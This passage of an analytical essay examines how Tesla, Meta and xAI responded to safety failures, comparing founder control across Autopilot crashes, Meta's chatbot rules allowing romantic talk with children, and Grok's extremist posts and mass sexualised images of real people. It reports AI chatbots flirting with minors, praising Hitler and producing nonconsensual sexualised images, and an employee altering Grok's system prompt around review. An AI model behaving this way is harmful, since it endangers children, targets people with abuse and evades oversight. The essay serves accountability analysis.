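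If the true benefit is even half as large, withdrawing FSD would lead to more deaths. But a system can reduce crashes overall and still have a defect that causes avoidable ones. NHTSA's investigations concern such defects, and Tesla's averages cannot rule them out.

Tesla's other defence is that the driver is responsible, and the evidence sometimes supports this. In one fatal crash in Texas, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. But NHTSA concluded in 2024 that drivers' misuse of Autopilot was foreseeable, which makes preventing it partly the manufacturer's job.

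### The securities settlement, the jury and the licence

The fastest concession came in a case unrelated to car safety. On 7 August 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, with "funding secured". The SEC sued him for misleading investors on 27 September and asked a court to bar him from leading any listed company. He settled two days later without admitting the allegations.

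Under the settlement with the SEC, Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million. Musk gave up the chair for at least three years, and Tesla agreed to add two independent directors and to supervise his public statements about the company. Robyn Denholm replaced him as chair that November. But within five months of the settlement, the SEC asked a judge to hold Musk in contempt over a tweet about car production, and the two sides then agreed on more detailed rules.

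Losing the chair did not weaken Musk's control over what Tesla said about safety either, because an independent chair can restrain a chief executive only if she is willing to question him. At the November 2025 shareholder meeting, Denholm, the chair, repeated the claim that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers.

The Florida case began in April 2019, when a driver using Autopilot bent down to pick up his phone and his Tesla ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla has appealed, with support from the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the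 court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

The award equals about 0.015% of Tesla's market value, and no product change appears to have followed from it. But IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla sped up settlements after a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. One of these, in September, concerned a driver who died in February 2023 when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a parked fire engine. At the time of the crash, NHTSA had been investigating crashes of that kind for 18 months. Confidential settlements compensate victims but keep evidence away from juries, which may reduce the pressure to change the product.

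California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) threatened Tesla's business more directly. In 2022 it accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla later added wording to "Full Self-Driving" saying that a driver must supervise, but it kept the name "Autopilot". In December 2025 the DMV ruled against Tesla, which faced a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV gave the company 60 days to stop using "Autopilot".

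Tesla complied in time. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that the company had dropped the term from its marketing in California. Tesla had gone further in January, when it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada.

Tesla may have lost little by conceding. Electrek (2026) noted that ending Autopilot pushed owners towards FSD, which Tesla was turning into a $99-a-month subscription. Still, Tesla had kept the name for more than three years after California's first accusation and dropped it within about two months of the ruling, so it probably acted when it did because of the deadline.

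### Temperament and voting power

In the model of the founder's choice, the threat of dismissal adds a term, *qJ*, alongside personal liability, where *q* is the probability that the founder loses the job for refusing a fix and *J* is the job's value to the founder. At Tesla, unlike at xAI, Musk's *q* could be above zero, and because the job is worth so much to him, even a tiny risk of losing it should matter. With the figures from the earlier example, a founder who owns 22% of the equity and runs no risk of dismissal waits until the company's expected losses pass about $191 million. If the job is worth $10 billion to the founder, a 0.2% chance of losing it offsets the $20 million private benefit and lowers that threshold to $100 million.

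Tesla's slow and partial fixes therefore suggest that Musk saw almost no chance of dismissal, or that he did not think Autopilot was dangerous enough to need faster and more complete ones. He has said publicly that Autopilot may be better than a human driver. A founder who believes this will resist restrictions whatever his share of the votes, and may think resisting them saves lives.

A founder evidently does not need a majority of the votes to produce this pattern. This counts against the simple argument that replacing dual-class shares with one vote per share would be enough to make a company respond to safety failures. Votes may still matter, because Musk's reputation gives him much of the security at Tesla that a majority would. The two companies therefore differ less in practice than their voting structures suggest.

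The effects of Musk's temperament and his de facto control also cannot be fully separated in this case, because both are present at Tesla. A more cautious founder with the same 22% and an equally loyal board might have limited Autopilot years earlier. Musk's handling of Grok's extremist posts and sexualised images of real people at xAI is a further but imperfect comparison, because no regulator can recall a chatbot the way NHTSA can seek the recall of a car.

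### Response record

| Point | Tesla's Autopilot and FSD |
|---|---|
| Time to first action | Released an update to detect emergency lights within weeks of the August 2021 investigation. Recalled Autopilot after 28 months. Dropped the name in California about two months after the state's ruling. |
| Whether the cause was fixed | Partly. Tesla strengthened warnings and checks on drivers, but part of the remedy was optional and reversible. |
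| Whether the fix held | Doubtful. NHTSA recorded 20 crashes after the Autopilot update and was still examining the remedy in May 2026. Complaints about FSD at intersections continued after the 2023 recall. |
| What was admitted | Tesla's recall filing said that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It contests the Florida verdict and withholds many crash details from the public. |
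| Who or what changed | Musk lost the chair in 2018 over a tweet, not over safety, and stayed chief executive. Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in 2026. |

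## Meta's chatbots and children

On 14 August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules covered Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, some of which play characters. Unlike Musk at Tesla, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. A lawsuit has made public some of what Meta's staff wrote about his decisions on these chatbots.

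### The rules and who approved them

The rules, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. They defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's AI products, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters account. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

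One example in Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that the child's body was a masterpiece. The same rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Somebody had evidently thought about where to draw the line, so the passages are hard to explain as a drafting mistake. Senator Markey pointed out in a letter to Meta that its rules repeatedly used children as examples, even though the company supposedly bars them from its platforms.

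After Reuters asked about the document in early August, but before the story appeared, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. On the day of publication, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the company should never have allowed such conversations and that the examples were errors that contradicted its policies. He admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently.

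Meta's first response was fast, but Stone said the company had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged. Meta also declined to release the new version of the rules. The rules also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and Meta did not comment on that example.

The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with teenagers, and the permissive rules stayed in force for more than three months afterwards. Deleting a passage from the rules also does not retrain a chatbot, so a model trained under the old rules may keep flirting until engineers train it again or filter its answers.

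### From the leak to the suspension

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into Meta the day after the Reuters story. On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. By the end of the month, Meta had announced interim changes to its chatbots' training. The Decoder (2025) reported that the changes would block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance.

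Like Meta, OpenAI was under pressure. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son. OpenAI, which no founder controls, also announced new protections for teenagers, including parental controls.

Meta announced parental controls on 17 October. Parents could turn off their children's chats with AI characters altogether or block particular characters. They would also see which topics their children discussed, but not the full chats, as Fortune (2025) reported. By then the FTC and the attorney general of Texas were investigating Meta and other chatbot companies. Fortune also cited a study by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, in which more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions and half used them regularly. Restricting the product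 therefore risked losing a large young audience.

Meta had still not released those controls on 23 January 2026, when it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters, at least temporarily, in the coming weeks. According to Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026), the suspension would cover users who had given a birthday that made them minors, and users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software suspected of being teenagers.

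The announcement came a week before Meta was due to face trial in Los Angeles over harm to young users, and ten days before another trial in New Mexico. Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about chatbots out of the New Mexico trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026).

| Date | What Meta did | Pressure just before |
|---|---|---|
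| Early August 2025 | Removed the passages allowing romantic talk with children | Questions from Reuters |
| End of August 2025 | Announced interim training changes | Senate inquiry (15 August) and attorneys general's letter (25 August) |
| 17 October 2025 | Announced parental controls | Investigations by the FTC and Texas, and lawsuits over teenagers' suicides |
| 23 January 2026 | Announced the suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters | Trials about to start in Los Angeles and New Mexico |

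The timing of Meta's steps is weak evidence of what caused them, because the inquiries and lawsuits overlapped so much that a step taken on almost any date would have come soon after one of them. The link is clearest for the first step, since Meta confirmed that it removed the passages after hearing from Reuters. The link is also fairly strong for the last step, because Markey had asked Meta more than once to keep minors away from its chatbots, and Meta partly did so only when two trials were imminent.

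### What the court filings allege about Zuckerberg

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of misleading the public about the safety of its platforms and exposing children to sexual exploitation. Before the trial, the state obtained internal emails and messages through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Some became public on 26 January 2026, three days after Meta announced the suspension.

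Reuters reported that the documents show Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations.

According to an employee's February 2024 summary of his views, included in the filings, Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions on AI companions than the safety teams had proposed, and favoured "choice and non-censorship". He did want to block sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers. The filings also include messages from March 2024 that suggest he opposed parental controls, according to the news site Storyboard18. At the time, Meta teams were working on romantic chatbots that users under 18 could reach.

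Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a control to let parents turn the AI off. The employee added that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had resisted and had described it as Zuckerberg's decision.

Safety staff also worried about how adults would use the chatbots. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, supported preventing adults from creating romantic companions that posed as minors, because such companions would sexualise minors.

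Meta replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively. It said even these showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to block younger users from accessing explicit chatbots and adults from creating underage romantic ones.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, so the evidence is what employees understood him to want, and managers sometimes invoke a chief executive's name to win an argument. But several accounts agree, and they are consistent with Meta's actions, since it did not announce parental controls for AI characters until 19 months after the March 2024 messages. His responsibility for the leaked rules is less clear because the people known to have approved them were members of his staff.

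His motives are uncertain too. If he resisted restrictions because he believed in free expression, acting on that belief was a private benefit in Bebchuk and Kastiel's broad sense. If he thought restrictions would make the chatbots less popular, he may have been pursuing profits that all shareholders would share.

### The trial and the judge's order

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in all. On 6 August a judge agreed with the state that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health. The New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), puts the total at $942 million.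 This case is separate from the privacy suit in which another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion.

Little of that money is a penalty for the chatbots. The jury considered what Meta had told young users about its platforms, and the judge's findings mostly concern features such as notifications and recommendations that connected adults with children.

The judge dealt with chatbots separately in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its age checks, yet it expressed what the judge called "exasperated surprise" that users did not use the chatbots as instructed. He found that such misuse was to be expected, much as NHTSA had concluded about drivers who misused Autopilot. He ordered Meta to prevent minors in New Mexico from having romantic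 or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for Meta to introduce the new safeguards, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

It also depends on Meta knowing which users are minors. A federal privacy law restricts the collection of data from children under 13, so the judge would not order Meta to demand such data, even to check their ages. Instead, he adopted Meta's proposals on age checks, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". If Meta believes a user is under 18 but cannot estimate an exact age, it must treat that user as a minor until the user proves otherwise.

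The judge refused New Mexico's request for an independent child safety monitor because the state was too vague about what the monitor would check. He may still appoint one if a particular requirement keeps causing disputes. Meta must report on its own compliance twice a year, and the state may have other agencies or outside experts review it. Any independent testing of the chatbot safeguards under the order will therefore depend on the state arranging it.

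The order may do more to prevent backsliding. It bars Meta from weakening the minimum protections for five years without the state's written agreement or the court's permission. Like the 2019 privacy order, it imposes duties that Zuckerberg cannot remove with his votes. But the five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta pays a bond, and Meta has said it will appeal. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Source NM that an appeal could take "months, if not years".

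The lawsuit seems to have changed Meta's conduct before the court ordered any changes. The judge found that the company had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the case. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it had launched 13 safety measures in the past year, including many that the state wanted. Meta also tried to stop the case by invoking Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and then tried to postpone the second trial. The court refused both requests.

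Section 230 may protect Meta less when its chatbots write the material than when users do. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material differs from producing it, though the legal question remains unsettled. In New Mexico, the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the state was challenging the design of Meta's platforms rather than users' posts, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (2026). But he declined to order changes to the recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because doing so might conflict with Section 230 and free speech rights.

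Meta also had some leverage. The state wanted it to verify with 99% accuracy that young users were at least 13. Meta replied that this would effectively force it to close its services to everyone in New Mexico, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta raises specter of shutting down service to New Mexico*. The judge did not impose the requirement, reasoning that strict age checks on one company would drive users to its rivals and that lawmakers should set rules for the whole industry.

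Investors seemed unconcerned by the judgments, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) compared with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. At that rate, Meta earns $942 million in less than six days. But New Mexico has only about 2.1 million people. If every state won the same amount per resident, the total would be roughly $150 billion, or two and a half years of profit. This calculation shows why the precedent could matter more than the payment, though it isn't a forecast, because state laws and juries differ and Meta may win its appeal.

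### Whether Zuckerberg's control made a difference

Zuckerberg probably slowed the safeguards before the leak. If the employees' messages are accurate, safety staff wanted parental controls in early 2024 but could not get them because he objected. It is less clear that his voting power allowed him to block them. A hired chief executive can also overrule safety staff, and nothing in the disclosed messages suggests that Meta's directors wanted to intervene.

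Zuckerberg's votes would matter more once the decision became public, because they weaken any challenge from the board. But directors usually need some encouragement from shareholders to act against a successful chief executive, and the muted reaction to the judgments suggests that Meta's directors would have had little of it.

After the leak, founder control did not visibly affect how quickly Meta responded. Zuckerberg could have withdrawn the AI characters from teenagers in a day without asking anyone, and the favourable theory of founder control predicts that he would have done so if he had thought them dangerous. Meta took five months to announce the withdrawal. OpenAI strengthened its protections for teenagers at about the same time as Meta, so the early changes at both companies more likely reflect pressure on the whole industry than how either company is controlled.

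The suspension somewhat supports the favourable theory, because Meta gave up young users' time on a popular product and Zuckerberg did not have to fear a shareholder revolt over it. But with the trials so near, a hired chief executive with good legal advice might well have done the same.

### Response record

| Point | Meta's chatbots and children |
|---|---|
| Time to first action | Removed the passages on romantic talk with children before Reuters published, but more than three months after the Wall Street Journal had reported the behaviour. Announced the suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters five months after the leak. |
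| Whether the cause was fixed | Partly. Meta changed the rules and the chatbots' training, but its safeguards still depend on estimating users' ages. |
| Whether the fix held | Unclear. The court barred Meta from weakening its minimum protections in New Mexico for five years, but the company plans to appeal. |
| What was admitted | Meta said the passages were errors and that it had enforced its policies inconsistently. It disputes the state's account of Zuckerberg's part and the court's findings. |
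| Who or what changed | Zuckerberg kept his posts and his votes. Meta revised its rules and must report to the court twice a year. |

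## Grok's extremist posts in 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, twice posted extremist material in public in 2025. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and in July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk founded the company in 2023 and presented it as a safer rival to OpenAI, where he had been a co-founder. By May 2025 xAI also owned X, the social media platform formerly called Twitter. Users of X can question Grok in a post, and it replies publicly from its own account. Its mistakes therefore come to light sooner than those of a chatbot that only answers in private.

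### System prompts

Both failures involved Grok's system prompt. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* defines a system prompt as instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's messages and that developers use to direct its responses. Rewriting a system prompt takes far less work than training a new model, and the new wording can affect every conversation at once.

The effects are hard to predict, though. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand these instructions and still only predict the next word.

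xAI had an early warning in February 2025, when someone at the company instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, according to Newsday (2025).

### "White genocide" in May

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X. For a few hours that day, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Someone who asked about a baseball player's statistics got an answer about violence against white South Africans. Musk has often claimed that white South Africans face genocide, a claim that a South African court has rejected.

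Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Newsday that someone had evidently hard-coded the response. Chatbots' answers usually vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points.

xAI corrected the fault on Wednesday, so within 21 hours of the change, and Grok's replies on the subject disappeared. It said nothing publicly until late Thursday. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) carries a time stamp that puts the explanation less than 43 hours after the change. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee who had got around its review process.

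The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, as CNBC reported. The company published the prompts the same day on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The prompts included instructions for Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media.

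xAI did not say what had happened to the staff responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Some later reports attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to the company, but WSVN traced it to one of Grok's own replies. The answers echoed Musk's opinions, but no public evidence shows that he knew about the change.

### "MechaHitler" in July

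Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the code behind Grok's replies on X. The next day Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler, in some cases without encouragement from users.

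Staff noticed the problem that morning. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot on X, which would put the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that users could still talk to Grok privately. xAI also removed the line about political incorrectness that day. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. The company apologised late on 11 July, more than three days after the shutdown, and restored public replies at about the same time.

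Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. xAI said the update had accidentally brought back some outdated instructions. It used "ablations", removing parts of the system to see what changed, to find which instructions mattered. It blamed three lines that told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of challenging them or refusing to answer. xAI said it had removed the outdated code and restructured the whole system, and it published the new prompt.

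This explanation is unusually specific, but it may be incomplete. The line added over the weekend and the outdated instructions were both in place when the posts appeared, so no one can tell from the timing how much each contributed. xAI's tests might separate their effects, but outsiders could not repeat those tests on its system.

The measures xAI promised in May did not prevent a second, worse failure. Either xAI's review of the July update missed the problem, or an important change had again escaped review. Outsiders could see the line about political incorrectness in the published prompts, but xAI traced the failure to instructions that had come in through other code.

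Governments also reacted. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdogan, and its remarks about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission, according to Maginative (2025). xAI had enough reason to stop Grok from praising Hitler even without government pressure, so the shutdown is weak evidence that the pressure worked.

### Grok 4 and the return of the old permission

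xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, while Grok's public replies were still off. Users soon found related faults. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. According to The Decoder, nothing in its system prompt told it to consult Musk's views. xAI announced corrections on 15 July. Willison (2025) identified the main one as a new line requiring Grok's answers to come from "independent analysis".

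The Decoder also found that Grok 4's prompt allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported. xAI had just removed such permission from the previous model, Grok 3. The permission is not necessarily harmful, since a well-supported statement can offend people and still be true, but xAI restored it very soon after a failure in which similar wording may have played a part.

The model of the founder's choice suggests why the company might remove the posts at once but later bring back the permission. Changing a prompt costs almost nothing, so *C* is close to zero, and the founder acts when the company's expected loss exceeds (*B* − *L*)/*a*. Praise for Hitler embarrassed Musk, so *B*, his private benefit from leaving the posts up, was probably zero or negative. For the permission, *B* may have been positive, because he had long criticised rival chatbots as "woke" and may have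 valued an outspoken Grok for its own sake. If the permission was worth $20 million to a founder with 40% of the equity and no personal liability, the founder would keep it until the company's expected loss exceeded $50 million.

Musk may instead have thought that an outspoken chatbot would attract customers, in which case all of xAI's shareholders stood to gain. A hired chief executive with the same commercial strategy might also have restored the permission.

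Grok produced abusive posts again in March 2026, two months after governments began acting against its sexualised images of real people. Harris (2026) reported in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* that users had started asking for "vulgar" comments and Grok responded with racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool football fans for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 of them.

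X began an investigation (Reuters, 2026, *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot*). The next day, British members of parliament questioned one of its executives (Carroll, 2026, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*). Unlike in July, users had asked Grok for abuse. But in its July explanation, xAI had treated refusing such requests as part of how Grok should behave, so the July fix evidently had not made Grok refuse them reliably.

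### The missing safety report

Leading AI companies usually publish a new model with a system card (also called a model card) that describes the model's abilities, its dangers and how they tested it. xAI released Grok 4 without one, although at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it had joined other companies in promising to be open about their models' capabilities and risk assessments.

Two AI researchers criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that even DeepSeek published such information, according to Futurism, and warned that Grok's "companion mode" could make users emotionally dependent. Both work for competitors, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a report. OpenAI and Google had themselves released some models before the accompanying safety reports were ready (Nolan,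 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The company may therefore have done more testing than its critics assumed, but because he gave no results, outsiders could not judge whether the tests were adequate.

xAI added safety information about Grok 4 to its website on 20 August 2025, six weeks after the model's release and after repeated questions from CNBC. That month it also published a risk management framework, which sets out its conditions for releasing a model.

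AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the framework would reduce risk very little. xAI's main condition for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was that the model lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. AI Lab Watch also objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kinds of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, so a stricter limit would not solve the problem.

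xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024, the month of the Seoul promises and a year before the first failure described here. The directors of a benefit corporation must consider the public as well as the shareholders, but usually only shareholders or directors can enforce that duty. With Musk in control, the status might have made little difference to how xAI handled Grok. Dropping it still removed a formal commitment that a later owner or a court could have taken seriously.

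xAI's relative standing has since worsened. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it fell from fourth to seventh, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists it among three companies with failing grades. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the same index. Founder control alone cannot explain why the two companies moved in opposite directions, since both have it.

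### Devin Kim's lawsuit

On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court, alleging that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim joined in 2024 and was promoted to a key leadership position within months. He claims he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety, especially with Grok, would lead it to break the law by encouraging discrimination or helping people obtain weapons of mass destruction.

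After the Hitler posts, Kim worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias, according to Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). Kim alleges that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, opposed this kind of work and told him it did not matter because "AI will kill us all anyway". He says Ba abruptly dismissed him just before he was due to present to xAI's leaders on AI safety.

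xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters, whose report Claims Journal carried, asked them for comment, and no court has ruled on the claims. Kim is seeking damages, and he filed the suit three days before SpaceX's planned share listing, when it was likely to attract attention. He had also just become president of the Center for AI Safety, so he has a professional interest in AI safety as well as a financial interest in the case.

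Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba, a senior manager, ignored those instructions. If that is right, Musk either did not know what Ba was doing or did not insist that he comply, since Musk could have replaced any manager who disobeyed him. A founder's secure control helps safety only if the founder checks that staff carry out safety instructions. An independent board committee might have given Kim somewhere else to take his concerns.

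### The case for xAI

xAI acted within a day of both failures, and in July it stopped Grok's public replies altogether while it looked for the cause. Tesla never withdrew Autopilot during its investigations. In its July apology, xAI also described what had gone wrong in more detail than Meta did when it called the rules for its chatbots a mistake. And in May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the only major AI companies to publish their system prompts, according to TechYes, whereas Meta declined to release its revised chatbot rules. Publication gave critics the means to notice when xAI restored the permission it had just removed.

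A fast response is less impressive here than it would be for a car or a social network, because changing a prompt takes little time or money. xAI has a weaker record on the slower, more expensive work of testing changes before release and training Grok to refuse abusive requests. It was also slow to publish safety information, although doing so would have taken few resources.

Musk's control probably did not delay the removal of the extremist posts, since he showed no sign of wanting to keep them. His control may have had more effect on later decisions, such as releasing Grok 4 on schedule. A strong board could have asked for a delay until the company had explained the failure, although it too might have gone ahead because of commercial pressure.

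### Response record

| Point | "White genocide" answers, May 2025 | Praise for Hitler, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Corrected the fault the same day, within 21 hours of the change. | Stopped Grok's public replies the same day, 16 hours after the update. |
| Whether the cause was fixed | Partly. xAI reversed the change and promised reviews and constant monitoring, but these did not prevent the July failure. | Partly. xAI removed the faulty instructions, but Grok could still produce abuse on request. |
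| Whether the fix held | The unprompted answers about South Africa stopped, but Grok posted extremist material again within eight weeks. | Doubtful. Permission for politically incorrect statements returned with Grok 4, and Grok posted racist abuse in March 2026. |
| What was admitted | Blamed an employee's unauthorised change without naming anyone. | Apologised and quoted the faulty instructions, which it attributed to outdated code. |
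| Who or what changed | xAI began publishing its system prompts. It announced no dismissals. | xAI revised its code and prompts. Musk stayed in charge. |

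## Grok's sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in revealing clothes or sexual poses. Grok made the images and posted many of them publicly. Some showed children. In July 2025, xAI had switched off Grok's public replies 16 hours after an update that led to posts praising Hitler. Elon Musk had the same control over the company in both cases, but this time xAI took until 14 January 2026 to block such edits for all X users, and Grok continued to make the images elsewhere.

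### What users could do with Grok

xAI opened image generation and editing to all Grok users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by Virginia that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes. A short written request was enough to alter someone else's photograph. Grok usually refused to produce nudity but agreed to show the people in photographs in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

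The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) describes people using the images, made without their subjects' knowledge or consent, to harass public figures and ordinary social media users. One target was Ashley St Clair, the mother of one of Musk's sons. According to TechSpot, she told the Guardian that Musk's supporters were using the tool for a form of revenge porn and had altered a picture of her as a child.

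### Estimates of the scale

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from those Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, as The New York Times (2026) describes. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The center identified 101 sexualised images of children. It then scaled these counts up to everything Grok had posted on X in those 11 days, about 4.6 million images:

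12,995/20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101/20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* calculates that Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute, and one of a child every 41 seconds.

The random sample is large enough that sampling error in the 3 million estimate is only about 1%. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on just 101 images. With sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in classifying the images could matter more than sampling error, because judging whether someone in a picture is under 18 is hard for both software and people.

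The 3 million figure is also a count of images, not victims. Some may show people who consented or who do not exist, and one person may appear in many images. But the estimate covers only images on X, so it leaves out those that users made privately in Grok's separate app or on its website.

The New York Times reached a similar figure by analysing 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One AI model picked out images containing women, a second judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Decoder reports the result as at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. The center's estimate works out at about 273,000 a day, but it also counts men and children.

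Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account on X for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok from 25 December to 1 January. The group found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly.

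### Warnings before December

xAI had reason to expect this. In August 2025 American consumer groups had warned the authorities about Grok's "spicy" mode, which generates explicit content. California's attorney general says that xAI built this mode into its image models and used it as a marketing point.

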